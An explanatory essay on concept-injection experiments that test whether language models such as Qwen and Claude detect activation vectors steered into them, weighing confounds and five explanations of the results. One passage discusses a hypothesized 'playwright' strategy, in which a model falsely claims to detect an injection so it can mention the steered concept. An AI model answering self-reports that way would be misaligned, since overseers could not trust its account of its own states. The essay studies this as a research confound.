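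Naming the concept during active steering is the easiest test to pass without noticing the injection, because a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model registers the thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* acknowledges a similar problem with two simpler prompts, "What are you thinking about?" and "What's going on in your mind?". A correct answer to these may reflect only an impulse to talk about the concept, since the model doesn't have to detect anything first.

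Steering toward a concept could make a model say "yes" when asked whether it detects an injection, whether or not it detects one, because "yes" lets it go on to mention the concept. A commenter raised this possibility in the LessWrong discussion of Morris and Plunkett's post, comparing the model to a playwright who can win $1,000 by working the word "aardvark" into a play. If a scene has a scientist stimulate a patient's brain and ask whether the patient feels anything, the easiest way to win is to have the patient say "yes" and describe an aardvark, whatever the character is supposed to be feeling. Morris and Plunkett had considered detection safer because a vector made from text in capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so they saw no direct way for it to produce a claim of injection. They accepted the commenter's point and added a note to the post.

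In Lindsey's follow-up, Claude could talk about a concept of its choice after answering "no". The detection rate was about the same, which is fairly good evidence against this route in Claude. One participant in the discussion proposed a harder test, in which the question names a concept other than the injected one. Answering "yes" would then lead away from the injected concept, so a model drawn to that concept should answer "no" more often. Sridharan's later experiment with "oceans" and "masquerades" was close to this test. The open models answered "yes" about equally often whether or not the question named the injected concept, so they showed no sign of the playwright's strategy or of any response to content.

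Removing the vector before the question, as in the Qwen experiment, stops it from acting on the answer directly. This doesn't fully exclude the playwright's strategy, because the altered cache could still make the model more likely to mention the concept. The prompt even tells Qwen to describe the injected thought if its answer is yes, so a "yes" leads to the concept, as it does in the play. But injection raised P(yes) most at layers where it no longer made Qwen talk about cats or bread. If a tendency to mention the concept had produced the "yes", both effects should have appeared at the same layers.

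A tendency to say "truth" doesn't favour the right digit in the shuffled list, so this measurement is the least affected by that tendency. Still, the injected pattern could persist and make one option stand out without the model treating the pattern as injected.

### Confusion about the source

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They use "introspection" to mean a report that is causally connected to an internal state and unavailable to outsiders without special access, and they do not claim that Qwen monitors itself. On the gaslight result, they reply that manipulated text also changes hidden states. A model that confuses the two kinds of interference may have access to the change but be wrong about its source. People make a similar error when they remember a fact but not whether they read or heard it.

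The reply is sound, but it implies that a "yes" is weaker evidence than the question suggests. If a model gives the same answer to a prompt and to an injection, the answer is evidence of a disturbance, but not specifically of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether their signal in Qwen distinguishes injections from other disturbances.

One set of prompts in their grid told Qwen, falsely, that the researcher had fine-tuned its weights, and asked whether it detected this. With the document on AI introspection, Qwen distinguished injected from normal runs with a balanced accuracy of 84% under the false description and 70% under the true one. The researchers infer that Qwen can't determine the precise nature of the intervention. In Vogel's single test with "cat", however, misstating the injection's location reduced the effect, so Qwen's answer may depend more on where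 the disturbance is than on what caused it.

### Five accounts of the Qwen results

In an appendix, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues compare five explanations, starting with the one that credits the model with least.

The injection may be a generic disturbance or a bias towards "yes" that moves answers regardless of the question. This is enough to explain the results for Llama 3.1 8B, where Hahami and colleagues found equal shifts on detection and factual questions. It can also explain part of the shift in Qwen's answers to questions the model is unsure about. It doesn't easily explain why random vectors have a small effect, and a constant push towards "yes" can't determine which digit the model picks.

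Concept output bias means that the injection makes words related to the concept more likely. This explains many of the cases where the model correctly names the concept in free text, especially where it does so less often once the steering stops. It doesn't explain how the model can pick the concept's number from a shuffled list.

**Anomaly detection.** On this account, a signal indicates that something about the earlier states is unusual but doesn't identify the concept. The gaslight confusions fit it, as do the many replies in which large open models claimed a detection and then guessed "apple". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite the list as evidence against this account, since each of the 24 prompts there gave at least 0.52 bits of information about the concept.

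The low end of that range is weak evidence, because an alarm can vary in strength. A signal with k distinguishable levels can carry up to log₂ k bits, so an alarm that was strong for some concepts and weak for others could carry 1 bit. The best prompt's 1.66 bits are harder to explain this way, because the alarm would need at least four levels, and those levels would also have to lead to the right names. With that prompt, and with "no injection" excluded, Qwen gave the correct option a probability of 99.9% for programming, 89% for death and 86% for truth.

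In **concept-specific intervention reporting**, the injected pattern persists, and later layers read it to answer the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues defend this account and class it as first-order. It fits the list results best, but it assumes a connection between the "yes" and the choice of concept that nobody has established. The scores in bits were highest under prompts where yes/no detection was at chance. This is easier to explain if a signal that something is odd produces the "yes" and a persisting pattern separately produces the choice.

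**Second-order monitoring** would mean that the model represents its own altered state as a state of itself. No result in Qwen requires this. Singh and colleagues would test for it by looking for an intervention that disrupts the report but leaves the first-order processing intact, and they mention the work on Gemma's circuit as a first step. Resetting the gate features in Gemma reduced detection far more than it reduced naming. But the strongest gate also responds to an emphatic "no" in ordinary text, so it looks more like part of the mechanism for denials than a representation of the model's own state.

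### What "knows" can mean

Each account gives a different sense to the statement that the model knows about the injection.

| Account | What "the model knows" would mean | Measure that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic disturbance | Nothing about the injection; its answers have merely shifted | A rise in P(yes) without matched control questions |
| Concept output bias | It is ready to say the word, but not aware of any interference | Free naming under active steering |
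| Anomaly detection | It can tell that something is unusual, but not what or why | A yes/no logit difference that rises more than on control questions with the same baseline |
| Concept-specific reporting | It can use the identity of the concept to answer a question | Mutual information from a shuffled list after steering ends, together with correct answers in the confusion matrix |
| Second-order monitoring | It represents the fact that its own state has changed | None of these measures alone; it would take evidence about the mechanism |

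For anomaly detection, the right-hand column describes a better experiment than anyone has run on Qwen, because the existing control questions have different baselines.

Philosophers disagree about which of these senses deserves the word "introspection". *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes the standard cases as those where a mental representation is explicitly about something mental. It also describes a hypothetical condition, "introspective blindsight", in which a person reliably guesses the answers to questions about their own mind without any feeling of looking inward. It is debatable whether this would count as introspection. Qwen's choice of digits resembles this condition in one respect, since the model gets some concepts right but writes that there was nothing to find.

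Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* discusses a "lightweight account", on which a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour, and argues that this standard is too weak. The list doesn't show that Qwen meets even this standard. The stored pattern for "truth" can guide Qwen's answer while representing only the concept of truth, but the lightweight account requires Qwen to represent its own state of thinking about truth.
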